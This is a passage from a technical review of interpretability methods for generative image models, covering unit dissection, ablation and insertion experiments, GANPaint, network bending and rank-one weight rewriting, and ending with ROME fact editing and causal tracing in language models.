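All these counts depend on the IoU cut-off of 0.05. Two masks of equal area reach it when they share only about a tenth of that area, which can happen by chance. Suppose a unit is active on a random 10% of all pixels and windows cover an unrelated 10%. They will overlap on about 1% of pixels and together cover 19%, for an IoU of 0.053. The two masks also agree on 82% of pixels, mostly because both are empty there, so the unit would pass the accuracy requirement too. Comparing each unit with hundreds of classes gives it many chances to reach the cut-off by luck.

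There are also good reasons not to set the cut-off much higher. One value in an 8-by-8 feature map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the picture, so a unit can't trace the outline of anything small. Bau and colleagues' project page presents unit 43 in the church generator as the unit that draws domes, but its IoU with domes is only 0.07, so a strict cut-off would have excluded it. In *Network Dissection*, which used a cut-off of 0.04, they had found that changing the cut-off affects how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank against each other. Comparisons between similar generators may therefore be reliable even if a total such as "245 of 512 units" depends heavily on the cut-off. But that finding concerned classifiers, and it is little evidence of whether any one label is right.

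The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues reduces accidental matches. It drops the information quality ratio and treats a unit as active only in the top 1% of its values, over all positions and images. A randomly placed mask of that size has an IoU below 0.01 with any class, well short of the study's 0.04 cut-off. But if a class covers more than a quarter of all pixels, a mask covering 1% of them cannot reach 0.04 even if it lies entirely inside the class. Scores from the two papers are not comparable because the masks differ in size.

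Any threshold discards information about how active the unit is. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label on classifiers and language models, including units whose correct labels they knew in advance. IoU was among the better measures, averaging 0.81 out of 1 for ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation, which needs no threshold for the unit's activity, did better at 0.88. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because one threshold setting rarely suits every unit. *GAN Dissection* partly avoids this problem by choosing a threshold for each unit and class, but the later study does not, because it uses a fixed 1%.

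A unit with a good label can still be inactive for many instances of its object. Unit 314 in the 2020 kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Its highest activation predicted whether a picture would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, but the generator also produced large windows while the unit was inactive. Bau and colleagues infer that other units may be able to produce windows too.

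### Comparing the labels with people's

Bau and colleagues checked the labels in *GAN Dissection* by hiring online workers to name the units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For each of the 512 units, five to nine workers saw the pictures that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. A unit counted as interpretable to people if at least half of its descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace", and 201 units met this standard.

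Dissection gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases the label was the same word that people had used, and most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". In a second round, workers rated whether the labels were accurate, and most accepted 149 of the 154 labels from dissection and all 201 labels from people.

This is strong evidence that the labels are usually sensible, and it makes accidental matches less of a concern, but it covers only part of the layer. The companion paper reports 245 labelled units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. If that is the same generator, people did not consistently name at least 91 of those units, and nobody rated their labels. In total, people gave no consistent name to 311 of the layer's 512 units, although this is one of the layers where objects are most common. Some of those units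 may still have had clear meanings, since "couch" and "sofa" would count as disagreement.

The result may not hold for other layers either. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had run a similar test on the AlexNet classifier. Raters found the method's label descriptive for 71% of the interpretable units in the last of AlexNet's five convolutional layers but only 37% in the first, where units respond to colours and textures. The comparable figure for the living-room generator is 149 of 201, or 74%. The generator's later layers also represent textures and edges, so raters might find fewer of the labels there descriptive.

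Raters cannot tell when a label is too general if they see only the pictures that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active only for pets. Among pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds to the first three. Both "pet" and "animal" fit those three, so a rater would be equally willing to accept either label. IoU also takes the other pictures into account, so "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. In a larger test, they randomly added wrong examples to each correct label until it covered twice as many inputs. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, while a score based only on strongly activating inputs did not fall for any.

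Raters in *GAN Dissection* saw only pictures in which a unit was strongly active, so their approval shows that the labels fit those pictures. Evidence that a label fits the unit's behaviour in other pictures has to come from the IoU, which is computed over all 1,000 images.

### Sofas or ceilings?

Workers rejected five labels because they saw only the 20 pictures in which a unit was most active, while dissection counted every active pixel in 1,000 pictures. For one unit, the top pictures show mostly sofas and a few ceilings, so people called it a sofa unit. In the larger sample, the active regions are mostly ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling".

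Bau and colleagues count this as a failure of the method, but both names accurately describe something the unit does, since it responds most strongly to sofas and most often to ceilings. The difficulty comes from giving the unit one label at one threshold. The fixed threshold in the 2020 study moves the measurement towards a unit's strongest activity, which might bring its labels closer to what people see, but would also ignore more of the weaker activity.

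Later methods allow more complicated labels. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), *Compositional Explanations* searches for logical combinations of classes. It could label this unit "sofa or ceiling". An extension divides a unit's activity into five ranges and finds a combination for each, so the same unit might match ceilings at moderate activity and sofas at the highest activity. The labels become more complete but longer, and a label with enough "or"s can fit a unit that has no single subject, which makes it less clear that the unit is the right thing to label.

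### Patterns without a label

Dissection gave no confident label to the other 47 of the 201 units that people could name. Some of them match things that the judge has no class for. Unit 11, for instance, responds consistently to the white bars at the top and bottom of a letterboxed picture. The counts above do not distinguish such units from those with no recognisable meaning.

Bau and colleagues expected better segmentation models to solve this. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tried such a model, though on classifiers rather than GANs. The model accepts any list of words from the user and assigns each pixel the word that fits it best, even if it had no training examples for that word. If no label fits a unit well, the user can add a word and run the search again. For one unit that seemed to respond to shop windows, the original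 labels were "trade name" and similar terms, because the list had no word for shops. Adding the missing words raised the IoU. A badly chosen word does little harm, because the search drops it if it matches the unit less well than the existing words.

The larger vocabulary also introduces errors. On photographs that people had already segmented, La Rosa and Gilpin compared explanations based on the human masks with those based on the model's masks. IoU scores were similar, but the explanations often differed. They shared 86% of their labels in the lowest of five activity ranges but only 56% in the highest, which matters most for dissection with a top-1% threshold. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player", while others are mistakes, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines.

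Abstract patterns remained difficult. The active regions sometimes had an obvious visual similarity that no word on the list described, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that segmentation models need to improve before they can handle such patterns. With an open vocabulary, a researcher could add "letterbox bars" to the list, but would first have to notice the bars, and the segmentation model would then have to find them. MILAN avoids lists by training a network to describe a unit's most activating inputs in free text. Like the workers who saw only the top 20 pictures, it doesn't take into account inputs that activate the unit less.

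### Distorted pictures

The segmentation network can also give units wrong labels. Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator, a WGAN-GP, whose images are often badly distorted. The segmentation network detected sky, ground and buildings in these images, so units received those labels even though the generator was trained only on bedrooms.

Bau and colleagues remedy this by ignoring units associated with unrealistic images. For each unit, they generate 200,000 images, select the 10,000 that activate it most, and compute the FID between these and 50,000 real photographs. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels for sky, ground and buildings. This cut-off is specific to this generator, and they note that the right value depends on the kind of image.

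The filter scores each unit on whole pictures, so it can miss a wrong label caused by a small distortion in an otherwise convincing room. It may also remove good units. If a unit matches something rare, such as a chandelier, nearly all of its 10,000 pictures would contain chandeliers, and that alone could make their FID high. In the bedroom generator, the wrong labels were easy to spot because sky and buildings looked out of place in a list of bedroom objects. If the segmentation network had labeled a smeared wardrobe as a door, the error would not have stood out in the list, because bedrooms have doors.

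## Units that cause objects

Researchers test whether a unit that matches trees also helps produce them by changing its activation partway through the generator, running the remaining layers, and checking whether trees appear or disappear in the image.

Radford and colleagues tried an early version of this test on DCGAN, in the 2015 paper where they also added and subtracted latent codes. They wanted to remove windows from generated bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in a sample of 150 pictures. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature map a weight, to predict whether an activation lay on a window. They removed all 200 feature maps with positive weights, across the whole image, and generated new bedrooms with and without those maps.

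After Radford and colleagues removed the 200 feature maps with positive weights, the generator mostly stopped drawing windows. Some windows vanished, and others became doors or mirrors, which look similar. The rooms kept their layout, though picture quality fell. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator represents objects separately from scene layout. But a positive weight only means that a feature map tends to be active on windows, so many of the 200 may not help to draw them. Radford and colleagues also judged the result by eye and did not compare it with removing 200 other feature maps.

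### Forcing units off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues worked with much smaller sets of units and used a segmentation network to measure the effect. Let U be a set of units and P a set of locations in their feature maps. The activations r of the chosen layer then split into $r_{U,P}$, which the researcher controls, and $r_{\overline{U,P}}$, which stays as the generator computed it. Ablation sets the controlled part to zero, and insertion sets it to a constant k:

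$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

The constant k depends on the object class but not on the image. For doors, k holds each unit's average activation at locations where the picture shows a door, with more weight on locations the door covers more fully.

The average causal effect (ACE) of the units U on class c is the difference between the two results, averaged over images and locations:

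$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

As before, $s_c(x)$ is the segmentation network's mask for the class. The measured effect would always be small for rare objects, so Bau and colleagues divide the mask by the average share of an ordinary picture that the class covers.

A toy generator with three units and four locations shows how the measure works. Suppose its later layers draw a tree wherever the activations of units 1 and 2 add up to more than 3, except in the sky, and unit 3 has no effect.

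| Location | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Tree drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn, left | 4 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| Lawn, right | 5 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Path | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

With a threshold of 3, all three units match the trees perfectly, so each has an IoU of 1 and the label "tree". The insertion constants are the averages over the two tree locations: 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Forcing the units off and on at all four locations gives these results:

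| Units forced | Trees after ablation | Trees after insertion | ACE | ACE divided by the usual share (2/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 has the right label but no effect. Ablating unit 1 alone removes nothing, because unit 2 still has a value above 3 at both tree locations. The trees disappear only when both units are off. Real generators have many more units that can substitute for one another, so ablating a single unit is seldom enough to remove an object.

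The ACE of unit 1 comes entirely from insertion. A positive ACE can therefore mean that the units can produce the object, that the object depends on them, or both. A researcher has to look at the two averages separately to tell these cases apart.

### Finding a set of 20 units

A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different subsets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit u a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly to intervene on it. At the chosen locations, a partial ablation replaces the activations r with (1 − α)r, and a partial insertion replaces them with αk + (1 − α)r, unit by unit. Because these numbers can change gradually, gradient descent can search for the best ones by minimising

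$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large values of α and so encourages small sets of units. In the toy generator, raising α for unit 3 would increase the penalty without changing any trees, so the search would push that α towards zero.

The search starts each $\alpha_u$ at the unit's IoU with the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. Most places in a church picture have no door and could not easily have one, so the search concentrates on informative locations. Half of the sampled locations already show the object. The other half do not, but would if all 512 units there were set to k. Afterwards, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the highest α and set the rest to zero. The number 20 is a convention for comparing classes and generators on equal terms, and the method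 gives no reason to think that every object depends on 20 units.

Units can also be chosen by IoU alone, without the search. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 layer-4 units with the highest IoU for trees in a generator of church pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area of trees fell by 53.3%, while other objects such as buildings stayed the same. The labels therefore help to find units that cause trees to appear, although nearly half of the tree area remained.

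### Objects that resist removal

In a generator trained on conference rooms, ablating 20 units per object class removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were harder to remove from other scenes, and in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes, windows turned into paintings, much as DCGAN's windows had turned into mirrors. The segmentation network counts such a window as removed, although a rectangular object remains on the wall.

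Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene requires it. A conference room needs chairs, and modern building codes require bedrooms to have windows. They did not test this hypothesis. One test would be to train generators on sets of bedrooms with different shares of windowless rooms and repeat the ablation on each generator.

A simpler explanation is that 20 units may be too few. Dissection found 65 sofa units in a living-room generator. If a conference-room generator has 60 chair units, ablating 20 would leave 40 that could still generate smaller chairs. Common, essential objects may also have the most units, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and a chair that survives ablation is not evidence that the generator has no chair units.

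Ablation can also make new objects appear. When the 2020 study removed trees from in front of churches, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed more of the building than it showed. The remaining units at those locations may have encoded a wall, but the later layers could also have extended the visible wall into the gap. This kind of filling-in does happen in a different generator. When Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, ablated a group of units that draws eyes in a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, skin appeared where the eyes had been, even though a face has no hidden skin behind the eyes for the generator to have computed.

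### Doors on churches

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object where there was none. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator and set them to fixed values k at one location of the 8-by-8 grid. A door often appeared if the location was on a building. Its size, orientation, material and style matched the building, even though k was the same each time. An existing door at the location could become larger.

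Doors were easiest to add over an existing window or on brickwork, and could not be added in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 study repeated the test at every location in 10,000 pictures, this time setting each door unit to the threshold of its top 1% of activations, and found the same pattern.

The segmentation network might be partly responsible for this, since it learned from real photographs and could overlook a door-like smear among the clouds. Bau and colleagues therefore traced the insertion through the generator's later layers, measuring how much each channel changed relative to its usual strength and averaging over the channels. The same small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer until it peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. This comparison uses only activations, so the difference between places is real and not just a segmentation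 error.

Bau and colleagues conclude in the 2020 study that the generator has learned a structure that prevents nonsensical pictures such as a door in the sky, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The intervention changes 20 units at one location, while the other 492 units there and all the units around it keep the values that produce sky. *GAN Dissection* notes that setting all the units at a location to k tends to produce the object strongly, so the door may fail to appear in the sky only because 20 units cannot outweigh the rest. Bau and colleagues do not determine how the later layers weaken the change.

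### Units behind visual defects

Some units are active in pictures with obvious flaws, such as smears and stains. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 and picked the 20 units whose pictures had the most noticeable flaws. This took about ten minutes. They then ablated those units and compared the result with that of ablating 20 random units.

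| Pictures | FID | Raters who found the changed picture more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 hand-picked units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units makes this some of the strongest causal evidence in the paper. Turning off 20 units does not by itself improve or spoil pictures, so the gain must come from the choice of units. But the FID scores come from 10,000 pictures that strongly activate the hand-picked units, and these pictures are likely to have flaws. The improvement would probably be smaller over a generator's ordinary output.

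Finding these units automatically is harder. The per-unit FID that Bau and colleagues used to filter out unreliable labels can also help identify them, and 10 of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had picked. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) describes a false alarm in a Progressive GAN for churches, where one unit had the fifth-worst FID of 512 even though the pictures that activated it looked natural.

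Tousi and colleagues labelled 2,000 generated pictures by hand as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on these and real photographs. A heatmap of the classifier's decision marks the flawed region in each picture, and a unit's defect score is its average IoU with those regions. The method is dissection with "flaw" as the object class. It identified a better set of units for one kind of shadow, but ablating the top 20 units still left distorted textures and a hole in a church wall.

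Each kind of flaw involved several units. The top 20 did not include all the units behind the distorted textures, and the textures improved when Tousi and colleagues picked out 15 such units by hand and ablated them. Ablating more units can also damage normal parts of an image. In one picture, it shrank a stain in the corner but degraded the trees and the church, which suggests that the units behind the stain also help to draw normal things.

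Their solution is to turn units down instead of off. If h is a unit's activation and DS its defect score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new activation is

$$h' = \lambda\,(1 - DS)\,h$$

With λ = 0.9, a unit with a score of 1 is set to zero, and one with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. Applying this to the worst 20% of units in each layer up to the sixth gave a lower FID than ablating units in a single layer. The comparison used 1,000 flawed pictures from each of three generators, one for churches, one for bedrooms and one for faces.

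### Activations the generator never produces

All these experiments are difficult to interpret because the later layers were trained on activations that the earlier layers produced. When a researcher sets 20 tree units to zero and leaves the other 492 unchanged, the resulting combination may be one that no latent code could produce. The image then shows how the later layers respond to an unfamiliar input, which may differ from what the units normally do.

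In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) call an intervention faithful if the unmodified generator could also have produced each resulting image from some latent code. Forcing a unit to a large value may not be faithful, because it can saturate later units and cause visible defects in the image.

To stay closer to normal activations, they replace constants with values from another picture. They generate two pictures from codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, take the activations of the units U from the second, and put them into the first. The average change at each pixel is the influence map of those units:

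$$IM(U) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,f(r_U(z_2),\, r_{\overline{U}}(z_1)) - G(z_1)\,\big|$$

Besserve and colleagues grouped units without using labels. They computed a map for every unit and put units together if their maps covered similar parts of the image. For a face model, the grouping was most stable with three groups, which roughly corresponded to background, face and hair. The face model was a variational autoencoder, which learns to generate images by compressing and reconstructing them, but a DCGAN gave similar results. Swapping the hair group between two pictures gave one person the other's hair without visible seams.

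In BEGAN, a GAN with more layers, swapping a group of units had a noticeable effect only when done in two successive layers. If the unchanged units can largely restore the original face after a swap in one layer, an ablation in one layer can also fail to reveal the function of the units it removes.

Swapping doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Each set of activations comes from a real run of the generator, but the combination may be new, because all the units in a layer normally depend on the same latent code. Besserve and colleagues used BigGAN to mix a koala picture with one of a teddy bear, and one result was a teddy bear in a tree. This has the same weakness as forcing units to a constant when used as evidence of how BigGAN normally draws teddy bears. However, the random ablations in the artifact experiment left the pictures about as realistic as before, so zeroing a small set of units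 does not always disrupt the later layers. Forcing many units, or forcing them to extreme values, is riskier.

### GANPaint

Bau and colleagues turned their interventions into a painting program, GANPaint. The user picks an object, such as a dome or a tree, and brushes over the area where it should appear or disappear. With α now equal to 1 for the chosen units at the brushed locations and 0 elsewhere, the program computes

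$$r_e = (1 - \alpha) \odot r + \alpha \odot (s\,p_c)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and $p_c$ holds the average activations for the object. The strength s is 0 for erasing and positive for drawing. The generator then works out the details, for example how a new dome should join the roof.

Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, extended the program to real photographs. A generator can usually reproduce a photograph only roughly, so they adjust the generator for each photograph. They keep the early layers, which determine the objects, fixed. A small extra network multiplies the outputs of later layers by factors close to 1 until the picture matches the photograph outside the brushed area. This adjustment takes up to 30 seconds. Raters preferred the adjusted result to the same edit without adjustment in 62.6% of comparisons.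 They were almost evenly split when comparing it with Laplacian pyramid blending, an older technique for merging images, and preferred the older technique 47.2% of the time.

These edits show that the effects are reliable enough for practical use, but they have the same limits as the experiments. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. Bau and colleagues attribute this to entangled representations, in which the units that produce chairs also affect other parts of the scene. GANPaint changes the activations for one picture at a time, whereas editing the generator's weights changes every picture the generator makes.

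### Network bending

Broad and colleagues developed network bending mainly for artists, who may want pictures unlike anything in the training set. The method groups units without a segmentation network. For each layer, they train a small network to identify which unit produced a given feature map. A narrow stage in this network compresses each map to ten numbers, so units whose maps have similar spatial patterns get similar numbers. K-means clustering then sorts the units into a few groups, five for a layer of 512 units.

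The user can then transform a whole group, for example by ablating it, multiplying its activations, rotating, shifting or shrinking its feature maps, or dilating them, which thickens their active areas. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, dilating one group enlarged the nose, and multiplying another by 0.1 removed colour from the picture. The method also works on sound. Broad and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on spectrograms (images of how the frequencies in a recording change over time) from 3,461 music tracks. Ablating one group removed the transients, the sharp onsets of sounds such as drum hits, and doubling its activations made the transients stronger.

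Broad and colleagues argue from one case that ablating units is not enough to determine what they do. In a church generator, ablating a group of units in layer 3 removed only a small piece of roof behind the foliage. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees and gave the church prominent gables on both sides. They attribute the weak effect of ablation to redundancy among the units.

Redundancy plausibly explains why the ablation had little effect, but it is less clear that the group controls trees or gables in ordinary pictures. Multiplying the group's activations by 5 probably pushes them far outside the range the later layers were trained on, and such a strong signal could mask the signal from nearby tree units. Broad and colleagues show only one example. They do not report how often the effect occurs across many pictures or compare it with the effect of multiplying a random group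 of units by 5.

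## Rules stored in the weights

A generator uses the same weights for every picture, whereas the activations that GANPaint edits belong to a single picture. A regularity that holds across pictures, such as church towers ending in spires, must therefore depend on the weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) call such a regularity a rule and present a way to change one rule while disturbing the others as little as possible. In a post about the work, Bau (2020) compares editing activations to changing a field in one database record, and editing weights to changing the program's logic.

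### A layer as a memory

A convolutional layer might have 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3-by-3 window. At any one location, the 512 input activations form a vector k, which Bau and colleagues call a key. This location contributes to a 3-by-3 patch of the output, and its contribution is a vector v of 256 × 9 = 2304 numbers, called a value. Arranging the layer's weights as a 2304-by-512 matrix W gives v = Wk. The layer's arithmetic is unchanged, but one can read it as a table that links what is at a place (the key) to what to draw there (the value).

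This reading goes back to work on linear associative memories in the 1970s. If the keys are at right angles to one another and have length 1, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

recalls every value exactly, because multiplying it by $k_j$ cancels every term except $v_j$. But keys of 512 numbers leave room for at most 512 such associations. With more keys, the keys overlap, and the best a matrix can do is minimise the total squared error. With the keys as columns of a matrix K and the values as columns of V,

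$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad W_0KK^T = VK^T$$

A generator doesn't learn its weights by solving this problem. But if V holds the values that the layer already produces, $W_0$ has zero error, and minimising the error means keeping the layer's outputs close to what they are now.

### Changing one association

Suppose that the key k\* should have a new value v\*. The new matrix $W_1$ must satisfy $W_1k_* = v_*$ and otherwise minimise the same error. To combine the two conditions, one introduces a vector of multipliers Λ and sets to zero the derivative of

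$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert WK - V \rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(Wk_* - v_*)$$

with respect to W. This gives $W_1KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the equation for $W_0$ and writing $C = KK^T$ leaves

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda d^T, \qquad d = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{d^Tk_*}$$

The change Λdᵀ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. For any key k, the layer's output shifts by Λ times the number dᵀk. Every affected place therefore shifts along the same direction, and d determines how far. The vector d depends only on k\* and the overall statistics of the keys, so it is the same whatever the new value is.

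A layer with two-dimensional keys and values shows what C does. Let the first number of a key mean "open sky above" and the second "masonry". Let the first number of a value be the height of the shape to draw, and the second the amount of stone. The layer starts as the identity matrix, so each value equals its key. A sample contains nine walls, one tower top and one treetop, and the aim is to raise tower tops from a height of 1 to 3. Then

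$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad d = \frac{1}{19}\begin{pmatrix} 9\\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 3.8\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.8 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last column below shows a simpler update that uses k\* itself as the direction instead of C⁻¹k\*.

| Place | Number in sample | Key = old value | New value | With k\* as the direction |
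|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 9 | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tower top | 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Treetop | 1 | (1, 0) | (2.8, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both updates give towers the right height, but the squared error over the other places is 3.6 with C and 10 without it. Including C reduces the error on walls, which are common, but increases it on the treetop, which is rare. The method minimizes disturbance to the other places only on average, so an edit can still badly damage something the generator seldom draws.

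### Horses with hats

Real layers also include style scaling and a step that removes negative values, so the formula for Λ doesn't hold exactly. Bau and colleagues keep the direction d and use gradient descent to find the Λ that brings the layer's actual output closest to v\*. For an object that covers several locations, they use a few directions instead of one, so the change is low-rank rather than rank-one.

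The user specifies a rule by copying, pasting and marking examples. In one case, the user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head, and marks the heads of a few other horses. The pasted picture supplies the new value, and the marked heads supply the keys. The method rescales the keys by C to discount directions that vary a lot everywhere, then extracts the direction they have most in common. The edit takes about eight seconds, and the model then generates horses of various sizes and poses wearing hats. On their project page, Bau and colleagues also turn children's eyebrows into bushy moustaches and replace a building's main window with blank wall.

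For a quantitative test, Bau and colleagues edited StyleGAN2 models of faces and churches and generated 10,000 pictures per edit. On faces they replaced closed lips with open-mouthed smiles, and a classifier counted the smiling faces. On churches they replaced domes with spires, and a segmentation network counted the dome pixels that had changed class. They measured side effects outside the mouth or dome with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical pictures. One baseline, fine-tuning, continues training all the weights on the examples. Another aligns each picture with the edited one and copies the pixels across.

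| Method | Smiling faces | Side effects | Dome pixels changed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| One layer, restricted directions | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Copying pixels | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the method restricts the direction of the change, and the restriction cuts side effects by a factor of seven or more. Raters who compared the two versions of a face found the unrestricted one more realistic only 6.8% of the time. However, the restricted edit raises the share of smiles by only six percentage points. The figure for spires counts any pixels that the segmentation network classified as "building", whether or not they look like spires. Turning domes into trees was harder,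 and 48.7% of dome pixels changed, compared with 10.2% for fine-tuning.

Another experiment compared rewriting with ablation. The church generator sometimes draws watermarks, which it learned from stock photographs. Among 1,000 pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most associated with the text removed all the middle watermarks but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units still left four of these and began to distort the churches. A rank-one edit removed every watermark and changed little else. Ablating a unit in every picture also changes the weights in effect, since it is equivalent to zeroing every weight applied to the unit's output. The rank-one edit can instead target a mixture of units, which seems to fit the watermarks better.

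The most abstract rule concerned light. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes with and without bright windows to search for a rank-one change to the weights that would swap the bright and dim reflections. In the pictures they show, the edited generator dims the table when a window appears. Some rules need more than one direction. A rank-three edit removed most glasses from faces but left some side pieces and the distortion of the skin behind the lenses.

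### Did the layer store the rule?

The low side effects are good evidence that the keys correspond to specific parts of a picture, such as horses' heads. If one direction selects horses' heads in thousands of pictures and hardly responds elsewhere, the layer's input must distinguish them from other places. A single direction would be unlikely to work across so many pictures if the generator drew each horse by unrelated means.

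The edits are much weaker evidence of where the old rule was stored. The algebra works for any matrix, and a later layer can overwrite an earlier layer's output, so an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the rule. For example, neither the training photographs nor the original generator's pictures had hats on horses, so there was no existing rule about hats to locate when Bau and colleagues added one.

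Their choice of layers does not settle the question either. They looked for layers where a small patch of features draws the same thing alone as it does in the full picture, and found layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 suitable. For reflections, they tried every layer and kept layer 6, where the rank-one edit fitted best. This suggests that layer 6 is a good place to intervene, but the generator might normally compute reflections across several layers.

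### From domes to facts

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to language models as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. ROME treats the MLP's second matrix as the memory. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Space Needle" as the key and uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Because the edit changes a plain matrix, the formula for Λ applies directly, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

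Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% on the paraphrased prompts and 40.4% on the prompts about similar subjects. A ROME edit that changes which city a Seattle landmark is in does not change the model's answer when it is asked which landmark is in Seattle, which takes a separate edit.

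Meng and colleagues also looked for the facts with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations at one layer and token and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered. Restoring middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token had large effects, and ROME also worked best there. They took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored in those MLPs.

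### Editing and location come apart

Tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. If a fact is easier to change where it is stored, edits at a layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

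ROME's average score exceeds 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there is little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more variance for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them. If so, tracing finds where the information normally is, while editing finds where one can override it.

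In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how an edit can work even when it is made in the wrong place. Along some directions, an MLP's hidden activations differ between subjects but have no effect, because the next matrix maps those directions to zero. Along others, the activations could change the answer but normally stay constant. An intervention that combines the two kinds of direction can use the first to distinguish subjects and the second to change the answer, activating a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov and colleagues show that a rank-one edit can do nearly the same thing, whether or not the layer holds the fact.

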